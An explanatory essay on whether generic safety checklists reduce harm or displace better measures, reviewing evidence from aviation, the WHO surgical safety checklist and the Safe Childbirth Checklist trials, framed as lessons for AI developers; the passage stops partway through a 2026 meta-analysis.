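# Generic safety checklists for AI developers: whether they work and whether they displace better measures

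## What a safety checklist is and how it can succeed, fail or displace

A safety checklist is a written list of steps or questions that people work through to avoid missing anything that matters for safety. US military aeroplanes carried such lists by 1920, hospitals adopted them widely from the late 2000s, and governments and professional bodies now write them for developers of artificial intelligence (AI). A checklist takes little effort to write and is easy for other organisations to copy, so it can spread well before anyone has tested whether it reduces harm. It can also use up hours, money or political support that might otherwise have gone to a measure that prevents more harm. This loss, called displacement or crowding out, can go unnoticed.

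There is little direct evidence about how checklists affect AI developers. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) covers 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools for handling ethical problems in AI development. Most of the evaluations looked at how easy the tools were to use and did not establish whether they changed the way anyone built AI. For now, conclusions about what a checklist does inside an AI company are therefore largely inferences from hospitals, cockpits and building sites.

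### Checklists and best-practice lists

The pilot's checklist before take-off is the standard example. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA, describe how someone reads out an item and a pilot sets the control or confirms its setting, then announces the result. One item is the position of the flaps, the panels on the wing that give extra lift at low speed. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed after taking off from Detroit without its flaps extended, and US investigators named misuse of the checklist among the probable causes. Such lists can be short. Catchpole and Russ (2015), in *The problem with checklists*, count 13 of them on a single folded sheet for an Airbus A319, with an average of seven tasks per list and at most three words per task.

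A list of this sort helps prevent slips, the errors people make when they act automatically while tired or distracted. AHRQ's *Checklists*, a primer from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, separates slips from mistakes, which often come from inexperience or poor training. A doctor who reaches the wrong diagnosis has usually not forgotten a step, and the primer suggests training, supervision and decision support for such errors.

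A best-practice list recommends measures for a whole organisation or industry and is usually written by a panel of experts. Unlike a checklist, it isn't meant to be used at a particular moment. Typical entries, such as "train all staff in security" and "have a plan for incidents", can't be read out and confirmed on the spot. In practice, the two forms overlap. Catchpole and Russ note that an official US checklist for preventing infections from intravenous lines has 18 tasks, including "empower staff".

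Either form is generic when it is a fixed list for use across many teams or projects, regardless of their hazards. Cockpit checklists are mostly not generic, because each airline writes one for each type of aircraft. But when airlines make their lists more uniform, crews can be given steps that their aircraft doesn't need. Degani and Wiener describe a company that flew both the DC-9, whose weather radar was strong enough to endanger ground crews, and the newer MD-80, whose radar was not. Management told MD-80 crews to switch the radar off at intermediate stops anyway, so that no pilot would forget to do so in a DC-9. That was a decent reason for the extra step, but the step protected nobody on the MD-80. A generic list for AI developers has to cover a much wider range of hazards, since the same questions would go to the makers of a translation app and the makers of a program that can move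 money between bank accounts.

### Four conditions

For a checklist to reduce harm overall, four things have to be true:

1. The items prevent harm when people carry them out.
2. People do carry them out.
3. Before the list arrived, people were leaving those steps out, and the omissions were causing harm.
4. Nobody gives up something better to make room for the list.

A list that fails completely at any of the first three has no benefit, and the effects of partial failures multiply. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, 20 of them happen because somebody skipped a step, and doing the step would have prevented half of those 20. If the list gets staff to do the step 60% of the times they would otherwise have skipped it, it prevents 20 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6 of the 100 incidents.

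Whether a checklist's items themselves prevent harm can be hard to establish. AHRQ attributes the success of the best-known medical checklists to strong evidence behind every item. But in a 2019 debate about the most famous of them, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, David Urbach and Justin Dimick object that nobody has shown that any step on the World Health Organization's list for operating theatres reduces deaths when applied alone. Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who worked on the list's first trial, answer that its purpose was to strengthen communication within the team. If they are right, the benefit comes from the conversation, so a team that ticks every box in silence would not get it.

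People also have to do what the list says, and they are less likely to when it is long. Degani and Wiener found one airline whose checklists for a short-haul jet had 81 items between engine start and take-off. Its pilots, some of whom would have run these checklists several times a day, worried about poor checklist discipline. Airlines don't agree on the right length either. For the same phase of flight in the same model of aircraft, the Boeing 757, one carrier required 50 checks and another 13. Long lists usually fail through surface compliance, in which people complete the form without doing or thinking through what it requires. Paper records will tend to miss this. Catchpole and Russ report that observers who watch a checklist in use typically see less compliance than an organisation's own audits record, and that signatures can encourage gaming.

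The condition about omitted steps deserves more attention than it gets. Urbach and Dimick point out that modern hospitals already required most of what the surgical list contains, which leaves less for it to add. Sometimes harm comes from a different kind of error, such as pulling the wrong lever, rather than from a forgotten step. Popular histories credit the checklist with making the B-17 bomber safe to fly, but Catchpole and Russ add that the levers for the flaps and the landing gear were easy to confuse, and that engineers had to redesign them.

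### How researchers test a list

Tests of a checklist can count the steps completed or the harm that occurs, and the choice matters a great deal. Berman and colleagues define effectiveness as the extent to which using a tool causes the desired outcome in a given setting. They distinguish this from efficacy, which is whether the tool can produce the outcome under ideal experimental conditions. The measures and study designs below differ in how close they come to measuring effectiveness.

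| Measure or design | What it is | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process measure | A count of whether people carried out the recommended steps | Whether behaviour changed | Whether harm fell |
| Outcome measure | A count of the harm itself, such as deaths, infections or security breaches | Whether harm rose or fell | Why it did; where harm is rare, chance can hide a real effect |
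| Before-after study | A comparison of results before and after adoption, with no separate group that did not adopt | That results changed | That the list changed them |
| Cluster-randomised trial | An experiment that assigns whole hospitals, teams or sites, not individuals, to use the measure or not | That the measure caused a difference, within the limits of chance | Which part of the measure did the work |
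| Stepped-wedge trial | A trial in which every site eventually adopts the measure, in a randomly chosen order | The effect of adoption, by comparing sites that have started with sites still waiting | Long-run effects against sites that never adopt; a general trend can also distort the result unless analysts allow for it |
| Intention-to-treat estimate | The effect of assignment to the measure, whether or not anyone used it | What introducing the measure achieves | What the measure does when people use it |
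| Complier average causal effect | The estimated effect on those who used the measure because of their assignment | What use does for that group | What it would do for people who ignore such instructions |

Before-after studies are the cheapest design and the easiest to misread. Urbach and Dimick observe that deaths after surgery had been falling for years for reasons other than checklists, so a hospital that adopted almost any new measure in that period could expect to see fewer deaths afterwards.

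Comparing people who completed the checklist with people who did not can also mislead. In one Dutch hospital, deaths showed no statistically clear fall after the surgical checklist was introduced, yet patients whose teams had filled in every item had less than half the odds of dying of patients whose teams had not. Urbach and Dimick attribute this gap to selection, since teams that finish a checklist differ from teams that don't. For example, an emergency leaves little time for forms, and emergency patients die more often. The intention-to-treat estimate avoids this problem because it keeps everyone in the group to which the trial assigned them.

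A drawback of the intention-to-treat estimate is that it averages over people who never used the list. The complier average causal effect corrects for this by dividing the estimate by the difference in list use between the two groups. In a hypothetical trial, sites without a list have 10 incidents per 1,000 jobs and sites assigned to use one have 9, so the intention-to-treat estimate is 1 incident prevented per 1,000 jobs. If staff at the assigned sites used the list on half their jobs, and nobody used it elsewhere, the whole gain came from that half, and the effect of using the list is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 incidents prevented per 1,000 jobs. This calculation is valid only if assignment affected incidents solely through use of the list. A training day that came with the list and that everyone attended would violate this condition, because the training could prevent incidents even on jobs where staff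 didn't use the list.

### Three kinds of displacement

Researchers do not ordinarily use any of these designs to measure what an organisation gave up for a checklist. Catchpole and Russ remark that people rarely calculate the resources needed to introduce, perform and maintain one. A checklist can use up staff time or money, or weaken support for stronger rules.

A checklist displaces staff time when people spend hours on it that they would otherwise have spent on a more effective measure. The starkest figures come from general practice. Johansson, Guyatt and Montori (2023), in *Guidelines should consider clinicians' time needed to treat*, cite a simulation in which a US family doctor with 2,500 adult patients would need up to 27 hours per working day to follow and document every applicable guideline. More than half of that time would go on prevention in people without symptoms, according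 to *Prioritizing Patients With the Greatest Care Needs* (Niklasson, Montori and Johansson, 2025). The same paper gives one estimate that doctors must treat five to seven patients with symptoms for one to benefit, compared with 40 to 1,000 for prevention. These workload calculations imply that doctors must leave something out, and they give reason to fear that doctors leave out the wrong things, but they don't record what any doctor actually dropped.

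Niklasson and colleagues want guideline panels to calculate the "time needed to treat" before they recommend an intervention. This is the time clinicians would need to provide the intervention to everyone eligible, as a share of all the clinician time available. In an invented example, a doctor who has 1,600 hours a year to spend with patients would use 167 of them, about a tenth, to give 1,000 patients ten minutes of advice each.

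Budget displacement works the same way, but with money. *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of pay-for-performance in primary care in the UK* applies British health economists' standard method for measuring it to a scheme that rewards family doctors for meeting quality targets. The method takes the health the scheme produces and subtracts the health other patients lose because the money is no longer available for them. Health is measured in quality-adjusted life-years, each equivalent to one year in full health. One estimate is that producing an extra quality-adjusted life-year elsewhere in the health service costs £13,000, so if a scheme costs £1.3 million, other patients lose 100 of them. At £20,000, the lower end of the official range, they lose 65. Whether a scheme is judged worthwhile can therefore depend on which figure is right, even though neither figure measures the scheme itself.

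A voluntary list displaces support for stronger rules when it makes legislators, managers or voters less willing to back a binding requirement. Suppose a parliament is considering compulsory outside inspections, the industry publishes a best-practice list, and the proposal fails because enough members conclude that the industry is already dealing with the problem. The list has then prevented the inspections, although no hours or money moved from one safety measure to another. A list could also increase support for binding rules, because a firm that already follows it has less to lose from a law that requires it.

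The same substitution happens on a smaller scale inside organisations. Degani and Wiener complain that the cockpit checklist in some cases became a "dumping site" for items meant to deal with poor discipline, or to convince managers and regulators that someone had resolved a particular problem. Each addition made the other items seem less important to pilots.

### Working out the net effect

For staff time, a single line of accounting brings the benefit and the loss together:

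**Net effect = harm prevented by the checklist − (hours used × share of those hours taken from a better measure × harm that measure prevents per hour)**

In an invented example, a software company adopts a security checklist that takes 200 hours of staff time a year and prevents 0.5 incidents a year. Half of those hours were previously spent on permission reviews, in which staff check who can get into which systems and withdraw access that nobody needs. Those reviews prevent 1 incident per 100 hours, so the lost reviews would have prevented 200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1.0 incident a year. The checklist's net effect is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 incidents prevented a year. The company is worse off with the checklist, even though a before-and-after count of the incidents it covers might well show a reduction.

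If all 200 hours instead came from slack in the timetable, or from meetings that prevented nothing, the checklist would take no time from a better measure. The net effect would be +0.5, and on safety grounds the company should keep the same checklist. The net effect falls to zero when a quarter of the hours come from reviews, since 200 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.5. A shorter checklist would also help if it prevented just as many incidents. At 50 hours, the net effect would be +0.25 even if half the time came from reviews.

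The estimate of harm prevented by the checklist should be an intention-to-treat figure, which includes people who fill in the form without thinking, because the organisation pays for their hours too. The estimate of harm prevented per hour of displaced work should be based on the hours actually lost. If reviewers start with the riskiest accounts, the last hour of a review prevents less harm than the first, so when the later hours are the ones lost, an average overstates the damage. A randomised trial can avoid some of these problems by counting every kind of incident at each site, since the total already reflects whatever work the sites gave up. A trial that counts only incidents on the checklist's own subject will miss the effects of that lost work on other kinds of incident.

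The formula also works for displaced budget, with pounds in place of hours. For displaced political support, the amount to subtract is the fall in the chance that a stronger rule passes, multiplied by the harm that the rule would have prevented, and any estimate of this will be mostly guesswork. Risk managers have a rough ranking of measures, the "hierarchy of intervention effectiveness". A BMJ blog post cites its low placing of checklists, double-checks and reminders, which all depend on human behaviour. The ranking is a reason to suspect that the displaced measure was sometimes the better one, but it doesn't provide the per-hour figure that the formula needs.

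The same assessment applies to current lists for AI developers, including the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the paper checklist of NeurIPS, a large AI research conference.

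## The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its surgical safety checklist in June 2008. The same 19 items apply to every kind of operating theatre, although WHO encourages hospitals to adapt them. *Improving Surgical Safety Through Checklist Compliance*, an audit from a teaching hospital, describes the three pauses in which the team goes through the list. At Sign In, before the anaesthetic, staff verify the patient's identity and check that everything is ready for anaesthesia. At Time Out, just before the first incision, the whole team confirms the procedure and its critical steps. At Sign Out, before the patient leaves the theatre, staff finish their counts to make sure no sponge is left in the body, and agree the plan for recovery. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role, and confirm that the patient has had antibiotics where appropriate.

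### The eight-hospital study

Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues first tested the checklist in eight hospitals, one each in Canada, England, India, Jordan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Tanzania and the United States. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals began using it with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. González Mariño (2024) reports in *Safety of surgery* that the share of patients with any complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, or from about 56 deaths to 32.

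The pooled figures combine hospitals with very different results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016), a review of 25 studies, gives the results site by site. Complications fell significantly, meaning by more than chance would readily explain, in only three of the eight hospitals, those in Jordan, the Philippines and England. Deaths fell significantly only in the Jordanian and Philippine hospitals, to zero in both. At the Philippine hospital, the share of patients with wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Each site was small, so some of the others may have improved without the change reaching statistical significance. Still, a hospital where one patient in five gets a wound infection has far more to gain from a reminder about antibiotics than a hospital where few do.

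Local study teams introduced the list with lectures and direct guidance, and staff knew that researchers were watching the results. People often work more carefully when observed (the Hawthorne effect), and a before-after study can't separate this effect from the effect of the list.

Health services adopted the checklist without waiting for a second study. The first study's results appeared in January 2009, and the UK's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required every hospital that performed surgery to report publicly how often it used a checklist, and six months later Canada's accreditation body made checklists a required practice (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*). WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

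### Ontario

The ministry's rule created a natural experiment, because nearly all the hospitals in a province of 13 million people adopted the checklist within about two years, whether or not they were enthusiastic about it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked all 133 surgical hospitals when they had started using it and could analyse 101. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period ending three months before the checklist was introduced with another starting three months after, which gave staff time to get used to it. The hospitals performed 109,341 procedures in the first period and 106,370 in the second.

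The figures below are adjusted for differences between the two groups in age, sex, general health, type of operation and several other factors. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly which true values are compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Before | After | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% (0.66 to 0.76) | 0.65% (0.60 to 0.70) | No |
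| Any complication within 30 days | 3.86% (3.76 to 3.96) | 3.82% (3.71 to 3.92) | No |
| Unplanned return to theatre | 1.94% (1.87 to 2.00) | 1.78% (1.72 to 1.85) | Yes, fewer |
| Deep vein thrombosis | 0.03% (0.02 to 0.05) | 0.07% (0.05 to 0.08) | Yes, more |
| Readmission within 30 days | 3.11% (3.01 to 3.22) | 3.14% (3.03 to 3.24) | No |
| Days in hospital | 5.11 (5.08 to 5.14) | 5.07 (5.04 to 5.10) | Yes, but trivial |

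After adoption of the checklist, the odds of death were 0.91 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), and the odds of complications were 0.97 times the odds before (0.90 to 1.03). Both intervals include 1, so chance could account for all of the fall in each.

The checklist may still have prevented some deaths in Ontario. The confidence interval rules out anything close to the halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study, but it includes a reduction of up to a fifth. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real and the checklist caused it, the checklist prevented about one death per 1,700 operations, or about 60 across Ontario in three months, which would be a worthwhile benefit.

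We can learn very little from the results for single hospitals. None of the 101 had a significant change in deaths, but a typical hospital performed about 650 procedures in each period, which at Ontario's death rate means only four or five deaths. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, but chance would produce about five significant results among 101 hospitals at the usual 5% threshold. The data on complications also came from administrative records, which are less reliable than patients' charts. That may help explain the apparent rise in deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, since it is hard to see how a checklist would cause clots.

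### Why Ontario and the eight hospitals differ

Deaths after surgery have long been declining, so part of Ontario's small fall may have nothing to do with the checklist. The decline can't explain why Ontario's improvement was so much smaller than the other study's, because it should have lowered deaths in both.

Haynes and Gawande raise two objections of their own. The first is that the Ontario analysis came too soon after adoption. But their 2009 study of eight hospitals also compared three-month periods, and Urbach and colleagues found similar results with longer and shorter ones. The second is that most of Ontario's operations were outpatient procedures, such as eye surgery, which hardly ever kill anyone. This is a fair point about the overall average. Among inpatients, though, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71%. That was slightly higher than in the eight hospitals, so there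 was as much room for improvement, but the rate fell only to 1.58%, a much smaller drop.

Ontario's hospitals reported compliance of 92% in the spring of 2010 and at least 98% after that, but perhaps their teams weren't really using the list. A coordinator in each hospital, often a theatre nurse, judged whether the team had completed it. In one Dutch hospital, teams fully completed the list for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. If Ontario's true figure was also 39%, and a half-finished list does no good, the average fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate implies a fall of 0.06 ÷ 0.39 = 0.15 points where teams used the list properly, or about a fifth of the original rate. To get a fall of a half, one would have to assume both the low Dutch figure and a true effect at the most favourable end of Ontario's confidence interval.

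At a Dutch hospital, patients with a complete checklist died less often, probably because teams skipped the checklist in emergencies. Patients whose teams left it blank had 1.57 times the odds of dying that patients had before the hospital introduced it, an increase that an unused checklist can't have caused.

Urbach and colleagues say that too small a sample can't explain their failure to reproduce the earlier effects. Their sample was clearly large enough to detect a halving of deaths, but it may not have been large enough to detect a modest benefit. By a simple calculation that ignores differences between hospitals, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to about 0.61%. It would often miss a reduction smaller than about one death in seven.

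The remaining possible explanation is training. Ninety-seven of the 101 hospitals ran some educational programme, but Ontario required no formal team training, and most of the other studies with large effects had combined the checklist with extensive training. Training may account for much of the benefit by itself. In a US study by Bliss and colleagues, which de Jager and colleagues describe, complications fell from 23.9% to 15.9% after three sessions of teamwork training, and to 8.2% when the checklist was added. If the checklist mainly helps teams that have already learned to talk to each other, Ontario's result is roughly what one would expect from a mandate that didn't require team training.

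In their article on Ontario's adoption of the checklist, Urbach and colleagues cite earlier estimates, including research Gawande himself led in the 1990s, that perfect care could prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. This gives reason to doubt the original figure, since a checklist that halved deaths would have outperformed perfect care. North American hospitals had also monitored patients' oxygen levels during surgery for decades, so that checklist item could add little there. This argument is weaker for the hospitals in Jordan and the Philippines, where usual care may have been further from perfect.

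### The randomised trials

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a stepped-wedge trial at two Norwegian hospitals over ten months. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist in random order, and the researchers compared 2,212 operations before its introduction with 2,263 afterward. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and the average hospital stay fell by 0.8 days. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that chance could explain. At one hospital, deaths fell significantly, from 1.9% to 0.2%, but this is weak evidence because it covers only the hospital with the better result.

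The main criticism is that the researchers excluded the 25.6% of operations in which teams should have used the checklist but did not comply with it. This departs from the intention-to-treat principle, and as in the Dutch hospital, the excluded operations may have been the dangerous ones. If the 2,263 operations counted were 74.4% of the total, about 780 were excluded. For the checklist to have had no effect on complications, about 44% of those would have needed to go wrong, more than twice the rate before the checklist. That seems unlikely. A complication rate of 30% is more plausible, and it would shrink the improvement from 8.4 percentage points to under 4.

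The trial has other weaknesses. Staff knew when they were using the checklist. The trial randomised only five specialties, which is very few, and their risks differ greatly, so the operations before and after the checklist was introduced were not of the same kind. De Jager and colleagues note that the checklist group had more emergency surgery, but that should have made the checklist look worse.

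A second randomised trial, by Chaudhary and colleagues, assigned 700 patients at a hospital in India to surgery with or without the checklist. In 2019 Urbach and Dimick called the Norwegian trial the only published randomised study of checklists, although de Jager and colleagues had already reviewed this one. The death rate was 10% without the checklist and 5.7% with it. The same staff could treat patients in both groups, so habits from the checklist operations may have spread to the others and hidden some of the benefit. Puzzlingly, the total complication rate hardly differed, at 52% without the checklist and 46% with it, whereas in Norway complications fell clearly but deaths did not. Bleeding was the only outcome that fell significantly in both trials.

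### Richer and poorer countries

Of the 25 studies de Jager and colleagues reviewed, 20 counted complications, which fell significantly in 10 and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18 studies and rose in one. Reductions were more common in developing countries. Complications fell in 5 of 6 studies from developing countries and 5 of 14 from developed ones, and deaths fell in 3 of 4 studies from developing countries and none of the 13 from developed ones.

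Hospitals in richer countries could explain this split if they were already taking most of the steps and had fewer complications to prevent. De Jager and colleagues treat this explanation as speculation and suggest that differences in how teams communicate could also matter. The evidence for the split is also weaker than the percentages make it look, because four studies is a small number and counting significant results treats a study too small to detect an effect as though it had found none. The zero for developed countries is also based on crude death rates. At the Dutch hospital, deaths had fallen significantly once researchers adjusted for differences between patients, with the odds of death 0.85 times the earlier figure (confidence interval 0.73 to 0.98).

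Only four of the 25 studies had a comparison group over the same period. In one of these, Morgan and colleagues tried to improve use of the checklist on a UK surgical ward with a day of teamwork training and weekly coaching. Complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8% on that ward and fell slightly in the comparison group. The study was too small to adjust for differences between the patients, so it is poor evidence of harm. But if complications had fallen by as much in a study without a comparison group, the result might well have been counted as a success for the checklist.

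Meta-analyses, which pool the studies statistically, give more favourable results. González Mariño examined three, which estimated that the checklist reduced deaths by 23% to 25% and complications by 27% to 44%. He rated confidence in all three as critically low. Most of the studies they pooled were observational, and the analyses did not deal properly with the risk that journals had mainly published successes. Pooling reduces chance errors, but if most of the studies overestimate the benefit, the average will too.

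### A weak tool or weak implementation

The case that Ontario simply introduced the checklist badly rests largely on the favourable results from South Carolina and Scotland. South Carolina ran a voluntary programme that gave hospitals coaching, team training and support from their peers. Haynes and Gawande report that deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed it and did not fall in the rest of the state. Staff in the hospitals that finished also reported better communication, and deaths fell most where teamwork improved most.

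The weakness is that hospitals chose whether to join and complete the programme. Urbach and Dimick point out that deaths across the state did not fall, and that hospitals able to finish a demanding programme probably differ from others in many ways. The hospitals that finished might therefore have improved without the programme.

The Scottish result is harder to dismiss on those grounds because Scotland introduced the checklist nationally. During a patient safety programme that made the checklist a key element, deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39%. Deaths among patients who had no operation showed no such change, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison doesn't rule out improvements specific to surgery, such as better anaesthesia or safer techniques, or separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

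Both sides of the 2019 BMJ debate had a stake in earlier results, since Urbach led the Ontario study and Haynes the eight-hospital one. Urbach and Dimick argue that a simple list that prevents half of all deaths after surgery would be one of the most effective measures in medicine, so the claim needs unusually good evidence. But the large effects come from before-after studies and from selected hospitals or patients, and they mostly disappear when researchers look at whole populations. Urbach and Dimick still want hospitals to keep using checklists, because they think the lists improve teamwork and give nurses more of a voice.

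Haynes and Gawande argue that the checklist changes behaviour only when teams get help using it. An early mandate in England without such help produced very high rates of completed paperwork but only patchy changes in practice. They accept that studies of the checklist may partly reflect which hospitals were ready to improve, but reply that motivated teams also need tools and that the checklist is among the best available.

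This defence is reasonable, but it becomes impossible to refute if its supporters credit every good result to the checklist and blame every bad one on the people who introduced it. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how well teams use the list independently of whether patients do better, but few have. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), a systematic review, describes the literature on how teams complete the list as scarce.

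Ontario mandated the checklist with public reporting but no required team training, and the benefit was small or nil. A government that plans the same policy should expect much the same result, whichever side is right about the cause. The dispute matters more when a ministry decides whether to pay for coaching or spend the money on something else.

Urbach and Dimick remark that healthcare staff are growing tired of ever more safety measures, many of them without good evidence, which is the closest either side comes to a claim about what the checklist displaces. If they are right, an ineffective checklist not only takes up time but also makes staff take the next measure less seriously. They don't measure this effect. The time the checklist takes is easier to estimate. If the three pauses last three minutes in total and involve five people, they take a quarter of an hour of staff time per operation.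 If the checklist caused Ontario's whole fall in deaths, that comes to about 425 staff hours per death prevented, which is a very good use of time. If it caused none of the fall, those hours prevented no deaths. The Ontario data don't show what theatre teams would otherwise have done with the time.

### Newer trials and reviews

Newer evidence suggests that a halving of deaths is an overestimate, at least in richer countries, but doesn't settle whether there is a smaller effect. The most informative recent trial is *A Perioperative Quality Improvement Program for Cesarean Delivery in Ethiopia* (Mammo, Feyssa and colleagues, 2024), which randomised the order in which nine hospitals adopted a programme of six measures against infection, including the WHO checklist. The hospitals also received training and feedback, which is close to the support that the checklist's advocates call for. Observers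 in the operating theatre recorded what staff did, so the trial didn't have to rely on the hospitals' own forms.

The share of operations in which staff met at least five of the six standards rose from 51% to 87%. Wound infections, the trial's main outcome, fell only from 10.7% to 9.9%, which chance could explain. An earlier pilot without randomisation had suggested a 35% reduction. Deaths among newborns and babies around birth fell from 5.7% to 3.0%. This change was significant and much more important, but deaths were a secondary outcome in a programme aimed at infection. The researchers had reliable follow-up for only 53% of the women, because the first round of telephone calls had recorded implausibly few infections and had to be repeated. Use of the WHO checklist rose only from 72% to 80%, so the trial is a better test of the whole programme than of the checklist.

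Adding more lists has produced equally ambiguous results. Storesund, Haugen and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System*, studied 9,009 operations in three departments of one Norwegian hospital, which supplemented the WHO list with checklists for use before and after surgery. The raw complication rate rose from 14.7% to 16.5%, but after adjustment for the mix of patients and for trends over time, the odds of a complication fell by about a quarter. Some adjustment was clearly necessary because the share of brain and spine surgery had more than doubled, but it reversed the direction of the result, so the finding depends heavily on whether it was done correctly. The study found no change in deaths.

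Two publications from June 2026 are no more encouraging. *Interventions to reduce postoperative mortality in low- and middle-income countries* (Phelan, Agbeko and Aregawi, 2026) reviewed 18 randomised trials with 95,521 patients. In four trials the intervention significantly reduced deaths, but none of these tested a surgical checklist. Two tested brain surgery techniques, one tested the management of patients' blood, and one tested reviews of maternal deaths combined with better practice after caesareans. These measures are more specific than a generic checklist, but none of them worked consistently across settings either. *Effect of a patient-driven perioperative intervention on health literacy* (Austarheim, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested a checklist that Norwegian patients fill in themselves. It did not improve their understanding of health information, but only about half of the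 patients returned the questionnaire. The study is part of a larger trial whose main hypothesis is that the checklist reduces complications.

Some reviewers remain much more positive about the checklist in poorer countries. *Transforming surgical care and safety*, a narrative review, presents it as a tool that saves lives where staff and equipment are short. A narrative review deserves less weight than a systematic one because its writers can choose which studies to discuss. Use of the checklist is also still uneven where it should help most. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that staff at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal did not fill it in for 38% of emergency operations.

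A trial that withholds the checklist from some hospitals is now unlikely in many countries. The checklist is compulsory in Norway, and González Mariño advises against randomised studies because so many countries have adopted it. Health services could still randomly assign some hospitals to receive coaching and regular observation, and leave others with the mandate alone. They could then compare deaths and complications across all operations, including those where staff did not use the checklist.

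## The childbirth checklist

Supporters of the surgical checklist blame weak results such as Ontario's on a lack of coaching. A large randomised trial of WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist, which dates from 2009, combined the list with intensive coaching. Staff in the coached facilities carried out far more of the recommended steps than staff in the control facilities, but babies died at about the same rate in both groups.

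The list has 28 practices to use at four moments: when the woman arrives, just before she pushes or has a caesarean, within an hour after the birth, and before she goes home. Its designers searched the medical literature for practices that address the seven leading causes of death among mothers and newborns, and left some out to keep the list usable (Semrau, Miller and colleagues, 2020, *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*). Staff take the mother's blood pressure, clean their hands and lay out a bag and mask in case the baby doesn't breathe. Just after the birth they give oxytocin, which reduces bleeding by making the womb contract. Each item has evidence behind it, which critics say is not true of the surgical list. Health services in at least 35 countries have used some version of the list.

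### The BetterBirth trial

*Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (2017) reports the BetterBirth trial in Uttar Pradesh. The researchers matched 120 government health facilities into 60 pairs by type, size and location. They randomly chose one facility in each pair to receive the checklist and eight months of coaching, while the other carried on as usual. The coaches, who were nurses from outside the facility, made an average of 42 of the 43 planned day-long visits to each facility, twice a week at first and monthly by the end. They encouraged staff to use the checklist and helped them solve problems, but did not teach clinical skills or bring any supplies except copies of the checklist.

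A separate team of nurses watched 4,888 daytime births in 15 of the pairs. They checked for 18 of the practices two months after the programme began and again at 12 months, four months after the coaching ended. The figures below are percentages of observed births, except in the first row, which gives the average share of the 18 practices that staff carried out.

| | Coached, 2 months | Control, 2 months | Coached, 12 months | Control, 12 months |
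|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 18 practices | 72.8 | 41.7 | 61.7 | 43.9 |
| Staff used the list at admission | 56.8 | 0.1 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Blood pressure taken at admission | 57.8 | 5.9 | 21.7 | 1.1 |
| Proper hand hygiene before the birth | 35.3 | 0.6 | 12.4 | 0.6 |
| No oxytocin before the birth | 67.8 | 29.5 | 51.8 | 25.2 |
| Oxytocin within a minute after the birth | 79.5 | 20.5 | 53.9 | 14.8 |

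These are very large changes in behaviour from a low base. Before the trial, the setting seemed nearly ideal for testing a reminder.

The researchers then recorded outcomes in the week after birth for 157,145 mothers and their babies, 99.7% of those enrolled. Perinatal mortality, which counts stillbirths and deaths in the first seven days, was 48 per 1,000 births in the coached facilities and 47 in the control facilities. The trial's main outcome, which combined these deaths with deaths and severe complications among mothers, occurred in 15.1% of cases with coaching and 15.3% without (relative risk 0.99, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.18). For perinatal deaths alone, the interval ran from 0.89 to 1.20, so a reduction of much more than a tenth is unlikely. The investigators, who included Atul Gawande, who had worked on the first trial of the surgical checklist, had no obvious reason to want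 this result.

Adherence fell after the coaches left. The gap between coached and control facilities shrank from 31 percentage points to 18, and use of the list itself fell much further. The researchers didn't collect data on why, but they suggest that facilities may have run out of copies, or that staff may have lost enthusiasm or thought they already knew the items. This decline can't fully explain the lack of benefit, because outcomes didn't differ significantly between the two groups during the months of intensive coaching either.

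### The 2026 meta-analysis

*The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), published in *JAMA Network Open* in February 2026, pooled BetterBirth with two smaller cluster-randomised trials, covering 169,511 births in total. In one of the smaller trials, in Aceh, Indonesia, coaches made 11 visits over six months. *Effects of the World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist* (Kaplan, Ichsan and colleagues, 2021) reported that only 5 of 36 practices improved there and that few staff took up the checklist. The other trial, in Pakistan, combined the checklist with skills training, a check of supplies and a year of light monitoring.

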